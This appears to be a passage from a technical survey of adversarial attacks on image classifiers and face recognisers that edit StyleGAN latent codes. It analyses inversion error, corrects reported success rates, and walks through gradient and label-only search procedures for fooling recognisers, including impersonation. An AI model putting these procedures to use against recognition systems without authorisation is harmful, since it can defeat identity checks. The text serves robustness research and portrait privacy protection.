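Feature-map encoders also do well on ordinary edits. When Lopez and colleagues added glasses to portraits, the FID against real photographs was 119 for e4e, 78 for PTI and about 73 for both StyleFeatureEditor and MambaStyle. Some of e4e's worse score must come from distortion, which also affects FID, as Tov and colleagues described, but nothing in the scores suggests that the newer encoders' greater accuracy made their edits worse.

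These encoders may have lost some generality. MambaStyle's Fuser learns from a set of predefined edit directions, and Yan and colleagues trained their editor on a list that includes smiles, age, glasses and hairstyles. Even within that list, large pose changes left parts of the face only half turned, with visible artefacts. A gradient from a victim model will usually point in a direction that no such editor has trained on, so an attacker who uses one of these encoders has to perturb the feature map directly or test how well the editor works on unfamiliar directions.

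## How inversion error limits fidelity to the source image

An attacked image differs from its source by the inversion error plus the change that the attack makes:

x_adv − x = (x_rec − x) + (x_adv − x_rec)

Write e for the first bracket, the inversion error, and d for the second, the adversarial edit. Euclidean distance obeys the triangle inequality, which gives

| ‖e‖ − ‖d‖ | ≤ ‖x_adv − x‖ ≤ ‖e‖ + ‖d‖

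Suppose that ‖e‖ is 0.10 and ‖d‖ is 0.04, both as root-mean-square changes on a pixel scale from 0 to 1. The total is then at least 0.06, if the edit points straight back towards the photograph, and at most 0.14, if it points straight away. The angle between the two changes determines the exact value:

‖x_adv − x‖² = ‖e‖² + ‖d‖² + 2 e·d

If e and d are orthogonal, the last term is zero and the total is √0.0116, or about 0.108. Orthogonality is a good default assumption when an optimiser found the code by minimising pixel error, because J_G(w0)ᵀ e = 0 at the minimum, where J_G is again the generator's matrix of derivatives. A small edit δ to the code changes the image by about J_G δ, so e·d is close to zero for every small edit, adversarial or not.

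In the orthogonal case, the larger change dominates the total, so a better inversion would help much more here than a gentler attack. Halving the inversion error to 0.05 lowers the total from 0.108 to 0.064, while halving the edit to 0.02 lowers it only to 0.102.

An inversion error of 0.10 is realistic. In *Out-of-domain GAN inversion via Invertibility Decomposition for Photo-Realistic Human Face Manipulation*, Yang, Xu and Chen (2022) ran several encoders on 1,000 portraits and measured the peak signal-to-noise ratio (PSNR). PSNR expresses pixel error on a logarithmic scale and is higher when the reconstruction is closer to the source image. The e4e encoder scored 20.3 decibels, or a root-mean-square error of about 0.097. Feature-Style scored 25.2 decibels, or about 0.055.

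Attacks on pixels can change a portrait much less than e4e's reconstruction does. *CLIP2Protect* (Shamshad, Naseer and Nandakumar, 2023) describes a privacy tool that inverts a face, tunes the generator to it and then searches for adversarial makeup that fits a text prompt. The paper's *Supplementary Material* (2023) reports a score of 19.3 decibels, or about 0.108, for this tool and 33.2, or about 0.022, for TIP-IM, an older tool that adds adversarial noise directly to the pixels. By this measure, e4e's reconstruction changes a portrait over four times as much as TIP-IM's attack.

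Shamshad and colleagues suggest inversion error may explain their low score. They give no score for the reconstructions before the makeup search, so this is hard to check. AMT-GAN, which transfers makeup without inverting the photograph, scored a similar 19.5, so the makeup may account for much of the difference.

### Why LPIPS scores don't add up

LPIPS need not obey the triangle inequality, because it adds up squared differences. Li and colleagues, for example, write the perceptual term of their inversion loss as ‖F(x) − F(G(w))‖², where F is the LPIPS network. For three points at 0, 1 and 2 on a line, the squared distances between neighbours sum to 2, but the squared distance from end to end is 4.

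For scores of this form, the square roots satisfy the triangle inequality. If LPIPS is 0.10 between x and x_rec and 0.04 between x_rec and x_adv, the score between x and x_adv can be anywhere from (√0.10 − √0.04)², about 0.014, to (√0.10 + √0.04)², about 0.27. The total change can therefore be large even when both scores are modest, and measuring it requires comparing x_adv with x directly. The same applies to the squared pixel errors that inversion papers report.

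### The error floor

For a given generator and latent space, some code comes closest to the photograph. Its distance is the error floor:

floor(x) = min_w ‖G(w) − x‖

However small the edit, an attacked image of the form G(w) can be no closer to the source image x than the closest image G can generate. *Unrestricted Black-box Adversarial Attack Using GAN with Limited Queries* (Na, Ji and Kim, 2022) describes Latent-HSJA, an attack that starts from a face the victim model assigns to the target class and tries to move its latent code as close as possible to the source's code. Even if the distance between the two codes fell to zero, the attack would return the reconstruction x_rec, not x.

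An encoder's reconstruction error is usually higher than the minimum the generator allows, because a single prediction rarely finds the best code. Further optimisation can remove the excess but cannot reduce the error below that minimum. *InvGAN* (2021), which trains a generator and its inverse together, gives some evidence of such a limit. Its reconstruction loss levelled off during training even when heavily weighted, which the paper attributes to the limited range of images that StyleGAN and BigGAN (another image generator) can represent.

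Enlarging the latent space or changing the generator can lower the minimum inversion error. In *The Devil is in the Details*, Bobkov, Titov and colleagues (2024) enlarged the feature map from 16×16 to 64×64 positions in StyleFeatureEditor, which cut LPIPS and pixel error to less than a quarter of StyleRes's. The method also needs its trained editor because of the larger map.

Generator tuning reduces inversion error, but it is slow because it must be repeated for each photograph. CLIP2Protect takes about 70 seconds per portrait on an Nvidia A100 data-centre graphics card, including 50 seconds for inversion and tuning. Shamshad and colleagues want to replace this stage with a single prediction of the weight changes, as in HyperStyle. HyperStyle reconstructs images less accurately than PTI, so the faster version might well start its attack from an image that is less like the photograph.

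The attacker can also add the edit to the photograph instead of posting the generator's output. Khine, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Latent Geometric Chords for Query-Efficient Decision-Based Adversarial Attacks*, compute

x_adv = x + G(z) − G(z_s)

where z_s is the photograph's code and z the attacked one. The inversion error cancels, and only the edit remains. Geometrically, this shifts the whole surface of images that the generator can produce until it passes through x, so the floor becomes zero. After 5,000 queries to the victim, LPIPS was below 0.01. Khine and colleagues used an autoencoder (a network trained to compress images and restore them) and not StyleGAN, but the cancellation works for any generator. The drawback is that the sum may not be an image that the generator could produce, so nothing forces the unedited details to fit the edited face.

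### What inversion tends to lose

Inversion error is concentrated in the parts of a picture that were rare in the generator's training data. *InvGAN* lists microphones, hats and backgrounds as harder to reconstruct. Yang and colleagues add hair, tattoos and accessories such as earrings. *StyleHEAT* (2022), a method for animating portraits, badly distorted the texture of a headband and left artefacts where a hand covered part of the face. However, the paper attributes these artefacts to talking-face methods in general.

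Yang and colleagues measured how much of the error lies in such regions. They trained a network to mark the areas that the generator could not reproduce and copy them from the photograph. The masks covered about 24% of the pixels. With e4e as the encoder, PSNR rose from 20.3 to 27.1 decibels, roughly a fourfold to fivefold reduction in squared error. The method also warps the generator's features to align them with the photograph, but PSNR was still 26.7 without that step, so most of the gain came from the copying. The 24% figure is less informative because the training loss sets an expected mask size of 25–30%.

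Li and colleagues observed that in some cases CLIP2Protect preserved the face well but significantly damaged the background, a visible fault in a portrait meant for posting. Face-recognition scores can fail to reflect this damage because recognisers usually receive an aligned crop of the face.

Faces are also the easiest of the common test subjects to invert. Tov and colleagues measured inversion error in five domains, using a generator trained on each. The unrestrained encoder in the table lacks the penalties that keep e4e's codes close to W.

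| Domain | Squared error, unrestrained | Squared error, e4e | LPIPS, unrestrained | LPIPS, e4e |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Faces | 0.03 | 0.05 | 0.17 | 0.23 |
| Cars | 0.10 | 0.10 | 0.32 | 0.32 |
| Horses | 0.11 | 0.16 | 0.36 | 0.45 |
| Cats | 0.10 | 0.14 | 0.41 | 0.48 |
| Churches | 0.09 | 0.13 | 0.32 | 0.40 |

Squared error was two to four times as high for images of other subjects as for faces. In one example, the unrestrained encoder kept a horse's saddle but gave the horse an unrealistic head, while e4e produced a better head but lost the saddle. An attack that preserves portraits well may therefore do much worse on animals or buildings, even with a suitable generator.

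Inversion can change what a picture shows when the picture falls outside the generator's training domain. *Seeing What a GAN Cannot Generate* (2019) inverted ordinary photographs with an older generator, Progressive GAN, trained only on bedrooms. Some objects disappeared, and a dining table with a white tablecloth came out resembling a bed with a white sheet. A generator trained on churches kept the large shapes in place but lost some architectural styles. The survey *GAN Inversion* (2021) warns more generally that photographs with attributes absent from the generator's training data can easily invert to something unexpected.

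### Success rates that include inversion failures

A classifier can respond differently to a reconstruction than to the original photograph, even when the reconstruction looks fine. *Ensembling with Deep Generative Views* (2021), which did not study attacks, tested whether averaging a classifier's predictions over a photograph and StyleGAN2 variants of it would improve classification. Fine-tuning the classifier on reconstructed images first helped, because they differ from real photographs.

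An attack on the same kind of reconstruction may therefore get credit for errors that it did not cause. Suppose that a victim classifies 1,000 photographs correctly. It gets 80 of the reconstructions wrong before any edit and 600 of the attacked images wrong, including those 80:

| | Right after the edit | Wrong after the edit |
|---|---|---|
| Right on the reconstruction | 400 | 520 |
| Wrong on the reconstruction | 0 | 80 |

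The usual calculation gives a success rate of 600/1,000, or 60%. But the edit flipped only 520 of the 920 images it could have flipped, or 56.5%.

For this correction, a study has to record the classifier's answer for both the reconstruction and the edited version of each image. The total errors before and after the edit are not enough, because an edit can also correct a misclassified reconstruction. If that happened to 30 of the 80, the 600 final errors would include 550 new ones, and the edit's success rate would be 550/920, or 59.8%.

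The correction can reverse a comparison between inversion methods. In a hypothetical test on 1,000 images, an attack using a fast encoder ends with 650 misclassified, 300 of which were already misclassified after reconstruction. An attack using a tuned generator ends with 600 misclassified, 20 of them already misclassified after reconstruction. The encoder attack appears stronger, at 65% to 60%. Among images still classified correctly after reconstruction, however, the encoder attack flips 50% (350/700) and the tuned-generator attack flips 59% (580/980). Encoders such as e4e do have much larger inversion errors than tuning, so the uncorrected rate would tend to favour them.

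A robustness test should use the edit's own rate, because it tests whether small semantic changes fool the model. Someone protecting a portrait cares about the total rate, because an unrecognised face is protected whether reconstruction or the edit caused the failure. But if reconstruction alone causes most of the failures, the adversarial search adds little, and the protection probably comes from the portrait no longer looking much like the sitter.

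### Lost identity helps dodging more than impersonation

Face recognition shows this bias most clearly. Let u be the embedding of the photograph, r that of its reconstruction and g that of another photograph of the sitter that the system has on file, all scaled to length 1. If s is the cosine similarity between u and r, then

r = s · u + √(1 − s²) · n

where n is a unit vector orthogonal to u, the direction in which inversion moved the face. The similarity to the photograph on file is

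r·g = s · (u·g) + √(1 − s²) · (n·g)

If n is unrelated to g, the second term is close to zero, because unrelated directions in an embedding space with hundreds of dimensions are nearly orthogonal. The original similarity then shrinks by the factor s.

Yan and colleagues measured an s of 0.51 for e4e. If two ordinary photographs of the sitter have a similarity of 0.60, replacing one with its e4e reconstruction lowers the similarity to about 0.31. Li and colleagues accept a match at 0.409 for the recogniser FaceNet, 0.302 for MobileFace and 0.241 for IRSE50, so the unedited reconstruction would already dodge FaceNet and almost dodge MobileFace. With Yan and colleagues' own encoder, which had an s of 0.96, the similarity would be 0.58 and all three would still recognise the sitter. The 0.60 is an assumption and s would differ between recognisers, but the example shows how much of a dodging result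 could come from inversion.

The same loss does not help an attacker impersonate someone in verification. If the photograph's similarity to the chosen target is 0.05, multiplying it by 0.51 gives about 0.03, which is no closer to the threshold. The attacker has to move the face towards one particular person, which random error is very unlikely to do.

Identification is a partial exception. For the target to rank first, the edited image has to match the target more closely than anyone else in the gallery, including the sitter. Li and colleagues' gallery contained another photograph of each sitter. If inversion weakens the match to that photograph, it removes the target's strongest competitor, but the target still has to outrank everyone else.

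Published results fit this account but can't confirm it. In the identification tests by Shamshad and colleagues, 77.7% of CLIP2Protect's portraits dodged, meaning that the sitter was not the top match, but only 18.2% made the target the top match. TIP-IM, which has no inversion step, had nearly as large a gap, at 67.6% against 13.8%, so most of the difference seems to arise because dodging is easier than impersonation. The tables don't include a baseline of unedited reconstructions, which would show how much inversion adds.

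### The missing baseline

Few attack studies report how the victim model handles unedited reconstructions. Li and colleagues do report that the recognisers matched 4.6% of clean photographs to the target, rising to 12.7% for one recogniser on one dataset. This is a useful check on their attack's 89.7% success rate, but it does not measure the effect of inversion. That effect is probably small for impersonation, for the reason above. It may be larger for image quality, since their FID depended much more on the choice of latent space than on the recogniser under test.

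Christensen, Snæbjarnarson and colleagues (2022), in *Assessing Neural Network Robustness via Adversarial Pivotal Tuning*, come closer to the right comparison. Their attack tunes the weights of StyleGAN-XL, a version of StyleGAN trained on ImageNet's thousand classes, to push a classifier towards an error, and stops when the image reaches a set distance from the photograph. They first discard photographs that the classifier already misclassifies. For seven images, they also ran the tuning without the term that rewards fooling the classifier, and one still fooled it. A figure caption gives the opposite count, six of seven, but the text elsewhere supports one. With so few images, a 95% confidence interval for the rate at which this tuning fools the classifier runs from below 1% to nearly 60%.

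For the same seven images, Christensen and colleagues compared each result with its photograph using CLIP, a network trained to match pictures with text. Average similarity was 92.9% without the term in the objective that rewards fooling the classifier, and 91.6% with it. The full attack reduced similarity by 8.4 points, and the fooling term accounted for only 1.3 of them.

Individual pictures are easy to misread without such a comparison. Christensen and colleagues list the removal of text from an airship among their attack's semantic manipulations. Inversion alone can lose such fine detail, so the fooling term may have played no part in the removal. Showing x, x_rec and x_adv side by side would settle most cases like this.

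Studies should measure an attacked image's distance from the original photograph x as well as from its reconstruction x_rec. Na and colleagues report LPIPS and identity similarity for their attack, Latent-HSJA, only from the reconstruction, but they measure HSJA, the pixel attack they compare it with, from the photograph. On a gender classifier with 3,000 queries, Latent-HSJA had an LPIPS of 0.041 and HSJA had 0.181. Na and colleagues used the pSp encoder, whose inversion alone produced an LPIPS of 0.161 in Lopez and colleagues' tests. LPIPS values from different papers are not strictly comparable, but most of Latent-HSJA's advantage could disappear if both attacks were measured from the photograph.

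Studies should also report how many images failed to invert. Na and colleagues required the classifier to give the reconstruction the same label as the photograph, and they drew 100 images at random from those that passed. This prevents inversion errors from being counted as successful attacks. But they don't report how many images failed, and those that passed were probably easier to invert, with plain backgrounds and ordinary poses. If half the photographs failed, the attack would be much less useful than its results suggest, even if it succeeded on all the rest.

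People need to label the images, because metrics can't establish that an image still shows its original class. If an edit has turned a dining table into a bed, a classifier that answers "bed" is correct. Christensen and colleagues asked participants to name the class of 40 images. They were right for 95% of the originals and 90% of the attacked versions, but for only 42.5% of images made by a pixel attack on StyleGAN-XL reconstructions. Participants should also label the unedited reconstructions, because otherwise researchers can't tell whether the inversion or the attack destroyed the class.

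## Searching the latent space for an image that fools the classifier

Early attacks on StyleGAN's style values mostly avoided inversion error, because they did not start from photographs. Poursaeed, Jiang and colleagues (2019), in *Fine-Grained Synthesis of Unrestricted Adversarial Examples*, sampled pictures from StyleGAN and changed the style values s and noise images n behind each picture until a classifier got it wrong. One step of their attack is

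s ← s − ε · sign(∇_s J(f(G(s, n)), t))

n ← n − δ · sign(∇_n J(f(G(s, n)), t))

where J is the classifier's loss for class t, so lowering it makes f more confident in t. The attacker can update the styles, the noise or both. In a targeted attack, t is the class the attacker wants. For untargeted attacks, Poursaeed and colleagues set t to the class that f considered least likely, which worked better than pushing the picture away from its true class.

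The sign function discards the size of each gradient entry, so every style value moves by exactly ε per step, and after k steps none has moved by more than k·ε. This bound is the attack's only limit, since nothing restricts how much the pixels change. Poursaeed and colleagues set ε to 0.004 for untargeted attacks. Against classifiers of scenes, cars and cats, these attacks took 6.8 steps on average, so a typical style value moved by at most 0.027.

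Attacks through the noise took only 3.7 steps, but their step size δ was 0.2, fifty times ε. Poursaeed and colleagues say the different step sizes make a fair comparison difficult, so the low step count may not mean that classifiers are more sensitive to fine texture than to style.

Three crowd workers labelled each of 4,800 attacked images, and the majority vote matched the intended class for 98.7% of those with style edits and 99.7% of those with noise edits. In a second test, workers judged 74.7% of StyleGAN's unedited images to be real, compared with 74.3% after noise edits and 70.8% after style edits. The unedited images provide a baseline, so the drop of about four percentage points can be attributed to the style edits.

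The labelling test did not cover faces, where edits are most likely to change the true label. In attacks on a gender classifier, some women looked more masculine after the edit and some men lost their beards. If an edit makes a woman's face look like a man's, a classifier that answers "male" may be giving the same answer a person would. In *Robustness and Generalization via Generative Adversarial Training*, Poursaeed, Jiang and colleagues (2021) reject the objection that coarse style changes might alter the correct label, and they give gender as their example, but they cannot rule it out without human labels for these faces.

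The 2019 attack can also start from a photograph. An optimiser first adjusts s and n until the generated image is perceptually close to the photograph, and the attack then proceeds as before. Poursaeed and colleagues show this for a few portraits, but the human ratings come from generated images. Their 2021 paper, which uses the attack to produce training data for classifiers, samples directly from the generator because inverting a large training set would take too much computation.

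Ye, Chen and colleagues (2020), in *HRFA*, took the step to photographs on a larger scale. HRFA, short for High-Resolution Feature-based Attack, changes the generator's input vector z instead of its styles. One of their experiments attacked classifiers with goldfinches and bald eagles generated by BigGAN, so it involved no photographs. The other inverted 3,000 portraits from CelebA-HQ into StyleGAN by gradient descent and then attacked the face recogniser FaceNet. Both used the loss

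L = ‖G(z) − x‖ + λ · L_net

where L_net is the term that misleads the victim. For a portrait, x is the photograph itself, so the loss counts inversion error as well as the edit.

On the portraits, Ye and colleagues compared HRFA with PGD, a standard attack that adds noise to the pixels. They measured likeness with SSIM, which compares the local brightness, contrast and structure of two images and equals 1 when they are identical. HRFA scored 0.757 and PGD scored 0.465. They then processed the attacked images with simple filters meant to remove adversarial noise. After a blur, FaceNet still failed to match 94% of HRFA's portraits to the sitter, compared with 6% of PGD's. After JPEG compression, it failed on 99.6% of HRFA's and 94.9% of PGD's.

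Blurring removes pixel noise but not a wider nose, so some of this advantage is expected from a latent attack. But blurring doesn't remove inversion error either. Ye and colleagues treat StyleGAN as reversible, but HRFA searches only 512 numbers per portrait, so its reconstructions could easily have lost much of the sitter's identity. They don't report how FaceNet performed on the unedited reconstructions.

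PGD was also a weak baseline for likeness. In the CLIP2Protect supplement, Shamshad and colleagues report an SSIM of 0.92 for the pixel-noise tool TIP-IM, far above HRFA's 0.757. SSIM scores from different experiments are only roughly comparable, but a gap that wide suggests that a more careful pixel attack would have preserved the portraits better than HRFA did.

The same kind of search can also mislead detectors of generated images. *Exploring Adversarial Fake Images on Face Manifold* (2021) describes such a search over StyleGAN's latent and noise inputs.

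### The objective and one step of the search

HRFA balances the victim's error against the distance from the photograph. Many later attacks also limit how far the code may move. With all three terms, the objective is

L(w) = L_f(G(w)) + λ_p · P(G(w), x) + λ_w · ‖w − w0‖²

where P is a perceptual distance such as LPIPS and w0 is the inverted code. L_f falls as the victim gets closer to the error the attacker wants. For an untargeted attack on a classifier, L_f can be the margin, i.e. the score of the true class minus the highest score of any other class, and the attack succeeds once the margin drops below zero. For dodging, L_f can be the similarity between the new face's embedding and the sitter's. For impersonation, it can be the similarity to the target's embedding with a minus sign.

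One step of gradient descent on this objective goes as follows:

1. Generate G(w), pass it to the victim and compute L_f.
2. Differentiate L_f back through the victim and then the generator, which gives one number per latent value.
3. Add the gradient of the perceptual term and the gradient of the latent penalty, 2λ_w(w − w0).
4. Multiply the total by the step size and subtract it from w. If the victim now gets the new image wrong, stop; otherwise repeat.

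On the first step w equals w0, so the gradient of the latent penalty is zero. If P compares G(w) with x_rec, its gradient is also zero, and only the victim classifier's loss determines the direction of the step. If P compares G(w) with the photograph x, its gradient is usually not zero when an encoder supplied w0, because encoders rarely find the best available code. The search can then correct some of the inversion error during the attack. A perceptual term measured from x_rec instead penalizes changes that bring the image closer to the photograph.

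The weights determine whether the attack can succeed. Suppose the margin is 2, the victim's gradient has a constant length of 0.5, and there is no perceptual term. The search stalls when the penalty's gradient cancels the victim's, at 2λ_w · ‖w − w0‖ = 0.5. With λ_w = 0.05 this happens at a distance of 5, where the margin would have fallen by 2.5, so the attack succeeds before the search stalls. With λ_w = 0.1 the search stalls at 2.5, where the margin has fallen by only 1.25, and further steps do not help. A success rate measured at a single λ_w therefore depends on the researcher's choice of weight as well as on the victim. Plotting success against the distance moved would separate the two effects.

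Poursaeed and colleagues use a sign step, which makes less efficient use of this distance. If the gradient for two latent values is (0.80, 0.01) and the step size is 0.1, ordinary descent moves them by 0.08 and 0.001, while a sign step moves both by 0.1. The second value hardly affects the victim, so moving it that far changes the picture but barely lowers the loss. Per unit of distance, the sign step in this example lowers the loss by 0.57 and the ordinary step by 0.80. However, a sign step has a predictable size even where the victim's gradients are tiny.

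### Why an attack in W+ can move less than one in W

An attacker in W has to apply the same change to every layer, whereas one in W+ can give each layer its own. Let g_i be the gradient of the margin with respect to layer i's code and δ_i the change to that code. For small changes,

margin ≈ 2 + Σ_i g_i · δ_i

if the margin starts at 2. Suppose that the generator has 18 layers, that every g_i has length 0.5, and that the gradients are orthogonal to each other.

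In W+, the shortest successful change goes in the direction opposite to the combined gradient, whose length is √(18 × 0.5²), or about 2.12. The attacker needs to move a distance of 2/2.12, or about 0.94, which changes each layer's code by only about 0.22.

In W, all the δ_i equal a single δ, and the margin changes by (Σ g_i) · δ. Because the gradients are orthogonal, their sum also has length 2.12, so δ must have length 0.94. But each of the 18 layers now moves that far, so the total displacement measured in W+ is √18 × 0.94, or 4.0, more than four times as long.

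This advantage depends on how much the layers' gradients differ in direction. W+ would offer no gain if all 18 gradients pointed the same way, because their sum would have length 9, a shared change of 0.22 would be enough, and the total would again be 0.94. If the gradients cancelled out, no small shared change would lower the margin. Gradients from layers that control unrelated features are probably closer to orthogonal than to parallel, since they can differ in 512 dimensions, but their lengths are unlikely to be equal.

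A shorter displacement is not necessarily less visible, because the victim's gradient can lead the search to the unusual codes that W+ allows. This problem is clearest in model inversion, which tries to reconstruct a person's face from a recogniser's label alone. Only the recogniser's score constrains the search, so a search in W+ easily reaches a very low loss with images that do not look natural. An attack on a photograph can also use the photograph as a constraint, but only if the objective includes it.

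*ImU* (An, Yao and colleagues, 2023) reports the same failure in an attack that started from inverted portraits. When they searched W+ with no limit on the change, the victim model classified almost every result as the target with a confidence of 1.0000, but the pictures no longer looked like natural human faces. With a squared penalty on the distance moved, as in the objective above, the success rate stayed at 100%, but some results were still odd, such as a green face.

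They think the problem is that the penalty treats all dimensions equally. Suppose one latent value usually varies by about 10 from face to face and another by about 0.1. A squared penalty is the same for moving either value by 1, but that change is a tenth of the first value's normal variation and ten times the second's, which probably puts the second well outside anything the generator learned.

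ImU replaces the penalty with a separate limit for each dimension. An and colleagues sampled 100,000 codes from the mapping network and reversed its last activation function, which makes their distribution close to normal. They measured the standard deviation σ of each dimension and clipped every change to a set multiple of σ. With this limit, 93.75% of attacks succeeded, compared with 100% under the squared penalty. But the images scored better on a combined measure of unnatural image statistics and pixel noise, at 49.2 compared with 56.2 (lower is better).

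Na and colleagues found the same weakness in their black-box attack, Latent-HSJA: a result was sometimes unusable even when its latent code was close enough to the source's. Latent distance is convenient for an optimiser, but it can't replace looking at the image. The privacy experiments by Li and colleagues, in which W+ did worse than W, also suggest that the shorter route through W+ is often not worth taking.

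### Choosing which layers to search

An attacker can keep some of W+'s freedom and avoid part of its risk by changing only some of the layers. Poursaeed and colleagues divided StyleGAN's 18 layers into three groups of six. Changing the first six produced coarse changes, changing the last six altered finer details, and the middle six fell in between. Across all their style edits, the visible changes included new colours, a different pose, and objects appearing in or vanishing from a room. Changing the early layers is riskiest for a portrait that its owner intends to post, because those layers control face shape.

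CLIP2Protect guides its search with a text description of makeup, such as "tanned makeup with purple lipstick", and a loss term that preserves the person's identity. Makeup is mostly colour and fine texture, which the later layers control, so the search can leave the early layers at their inverted values, which preserves the pose and face shape from the inversion.

The restriction makes the attack harder. In the example above, an attacker who can change only the last six layers has a combined gradient of √(6 × 0.5²), or 1.22, and has to move by 1.63 instead of 0.94. With the last ten layers, the distance is 1.26. In practice, the added distance depends on the recogniser under attack. If it relies heavily on skin texture, it would have large gradients in the later layers, and restricting the attack to those layers would add little distance. A recogniser that relies on the geometry of the face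 would be much harder to fool with makeup. An attacker can narrow the search further, to single style channels.

Shamshad and colleagues tested dodging with 500 people from each of two datasets, CelebA-HQ and the lower-quality LFW. They attacked each of four recognisers using the other three as surrogates, without access to the victim's gradients. The table gives the percentage of portraits that the victim failed to match to the sitter.

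| Victim | CLIP2Protect, CelebA-HQ | TIP-IM, CelebA-HQ | CLIP2Protect, LFW | TIP-IM, LFW |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| IRSE50 | 83.4 | 71.2 | 79.6 | 71.8 |
| IR152 | 83.6 | 69.4 | 80.2 | 76.1 |
| FaceNet | 93.5 | 88.2 | 86.5 | 80.6 |
| MobileFace | 62.8 | 59.0 | 73.3 | 62.9 |

CLIP2Protect beat TIP-IM in every column, by eight points on average. Both tools fooled FaceNet most easily. TIP-IM doesn't use inversion, so identity lost in the reconstructions can't fully explain FaceNet's vulnerability.

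The PSNR scores showed that the gain in protection came with a larger change to the picture. SSIM gives the same ranking, with 0.75 for CLIP2Protect, 0.79 for AMT-GAN and 0.92 for TIP-IM. CLIP2Protect's score is almost the same as HRFA's 0.757, although CLIP2Protect tunes the generator to each face and HRFA does not. The makeup the user requested lowers both PSNR and SSIM, so a fairer test would compare the protected portrait with a version made with the same makeup but without the adversarial term.

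Text guidance adds another conflict, because the makeup description and the recogniser's gradient pull the latent code in different directions. A stronger attack may therefore produce makeup that no longer fits the description. *Machine Pareidolia* (2026), which protects portraits by editing their emotional expression, still calls it an open challenge to combine adversarial noise effectively with edits guided by the image-text network CLIP.

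### Searching without the victim's gradients

When a victim returns only a label, step 2 of the search is impossible, so Latent-HSJA searches along the label boundary instead. It inverts the source and a photograph of the target class, starts from the second code, and then repeats a cycle:

1. Search along the line between the current code and the source's code for the point where the label changes.
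2. Try small random changes around that point and record which of them keep the target label. Their average estimates the direction that leads away from the boundary.
3. Step in that direction, then return to the boundary at a point closer to the source.

The image never leaves the target class, so the success rate is 100% by construction and should not be compared with the success rates of gradient attacks. The final image's similarity to the source does vary, so Na and colleagues report it at different numbers of queries.

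Na and colleagues took the codes from the pSp encoder because optimisation tended to overfit. An overfitted code reproduces the photograph, but nearby codes produce images that look wrong, and the attack searches only nearby codes. The same fault makes such codes hard to edit by age or pose, and they found that it could make the attack fail. This is some evidence that the trade-off between reconstruction and editability affects attacks, at least when they search W+.

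The next table compares Latent-HSJA with HSJA, the same method applied to pixels, on a classifier that recognises 307 people. A separate face recogniser measures identity similarity, and higher scores are better.

| Queries | LPIPS, Latent-HSJA | LPIPS, HSJA | Identity similarity, Latent-HSJA | Identity similarity, HSJA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 500 | 0.164 | 0.313 | 0.665 | 0.538 |
| 3,000 | 0.072 | 0.187 | 0.779 | 0.663 |
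| 5,000 | 0.061 | 0.132 | 0.797 | 0.728 |
| 10,000 | 0.053 | 0.067 | 0.811 | 0.821 |
| 20,000 | 0.049 | 0.029 | 0.819 | 0.895 |

The latent search makes quick progress because even its first images are plausible faces, whereas the pixel search begins with a visible blend of two photographs. But its gains soon flatten, and by 20,000 queries the pixel search is ahead on both measures, even though the latent method's scores leave out its inversion error. Na and colleagues suggest a hybrid that starts in the latent space and finishes in another space, which looks sensible given these numbers.

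With the company's permission, they also attacked a celebrity-recognition service from Clarifai that covers more than 10,000 people. Over five runs of about 20,000 queries, LPIPS averaged 0.125 and identity similarity 0.694. Both are clearly worse than on the smaller classifier, probably in part because each identity has a smaller region of the latent space when there are so many.

*Untargeted Evasion Attacks on Deep Neural Networks Using StyleGAN* (2025) applies almost the same method to untargeted attacks. It uses pSp to invert two photographs, the source and a randomly chosen second face, into W+. HSJA then moves the second code towards the first while the victim still mislabels the resulting image. On CelebA-HQ, against a ResNet18 victim, the paper reports 100% success and an LPIPS of 0.069 after 3,000 iterations, which took 4 minutes and 20 seconds.

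We can learn little about the victim classifier from the 100% success rate, because the attack had already reached it by 300 iterations and a search that begins with another person's face has a different label from the start in nearly every case. On FFHQ, a more varied set of portraits, the paper reports a success rate of only 67% at 100 iterations against DenseNet121. This lower rate is hard to reconcile with a method that is supposed to stay on the wrong side of the decision boundary throughout.

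On the same portraits, LPIPS fell from 0.24 at 100 iterations to 0.19 at 300, 0.13 at 1,000 and 0.06 at 3,000. An attacker who stopped once the success rate reached 100% would therefore have produced a much less faithful image than one would expect from the headline figure.

The paper does not specify whether its LPIPS of 0.069 compares the attacked image with the photograph or with pSp's reconstruction of it, but the reconstruction is more likely. pSp's reconstruction alone scored 0.161 in Lopez and colleagues' tests. The attack moves towards the code of that reconstruction, so it would be surprising if the attacked image were less than half as far from the photograph. The 0.069 therefore probably excludes most of the inversion error.

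The 2025 paper also describes its victim model inconsistently, as a gender classifier in one place and as a facial recognition model with 87.8% accuracy in another. It was probably an identity classifier, because Na and colleagues' ResNet18 scored 87.82% on identity and 98.55% on gender with the same split of the same dataset. The difference matters because a gender classifier has only one wrong answer, so an untargeted attack on it would be the same as a targeted one.

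### One change for several photographs

All the attacks so far treat each photograph separately. ImU looks for one change that works on several photographs of the same person in different poses. If w_k is the code of photograph k and n_k its noise images, the search is for a single direction d that minimises the average of

L_f(G(w_k + d, n_k))

over all the photographs. This makes a demanding test of inversion, because adding d has to mean the same thing at every w_k.

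An and colleagues argue that ordinary inversion doesn't provide this. StyleGAN has no built-in representation of identity, so when an encoder or optimiser inverts five photographs of one person separately, the five codes may be no more related than those of five strangers. The e4e encoder turned most of their test faces nearly upright and changed the shape of the eyes, nose and mouth. Optimisation reproduced the poses better than e4e did, but reproduced fine features such as the eyes less well.

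An and colleagues address this by taking pose out of the latent code. In a StyleGAN trained on aligned faces, noise changes only small details. They used one trained on faces in their original positions, where the noise at the 4×4 layer set the pose of the head. The same noise gave the same pose even with different latent codes. A plausible reason is that training begins with 4×4 images, in which little more than the pose is visible.

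To invert a photograph, ImU first generates a set of faces with different 4×4 noise and measures how far each head is turned, using the ratio between the widths of the left and right halves of the face. It selects the face whose ratio is closest to the photograph's, then rotates and rescales the photograph to match. ImU then holds that face's noise fixed to account for the pose and searches W+ for a code that describes the rest, minimising LPIPS between the generated image and the photograph.

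This separation is less clean for photographs than for generated faces. When An and colleagues kept an inverted code and swapped in different 4×4 noise, some of the results were badly distorted. They attribute this to the inverted codes being distributed very differently from the codes the generator saw in training. For the same reason, the method has to invert every photograph, instead of inverting one and changing the noise to turn the head.

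A shared direction makes the attack weaker than separate ones. In one example with eight photographs, the victim classifier's confidence in the target was almost exactly 1 for every picture with separate directions, but ranged from 0.49 to nearly 1.00 with a shared one. However, the shared direction produced a more consistent visual change across the pictures. In a survey of 100 people, about 95% could match two poses of the same face by their shared style, and all of them still recognised the edited face as the original person and not the target.

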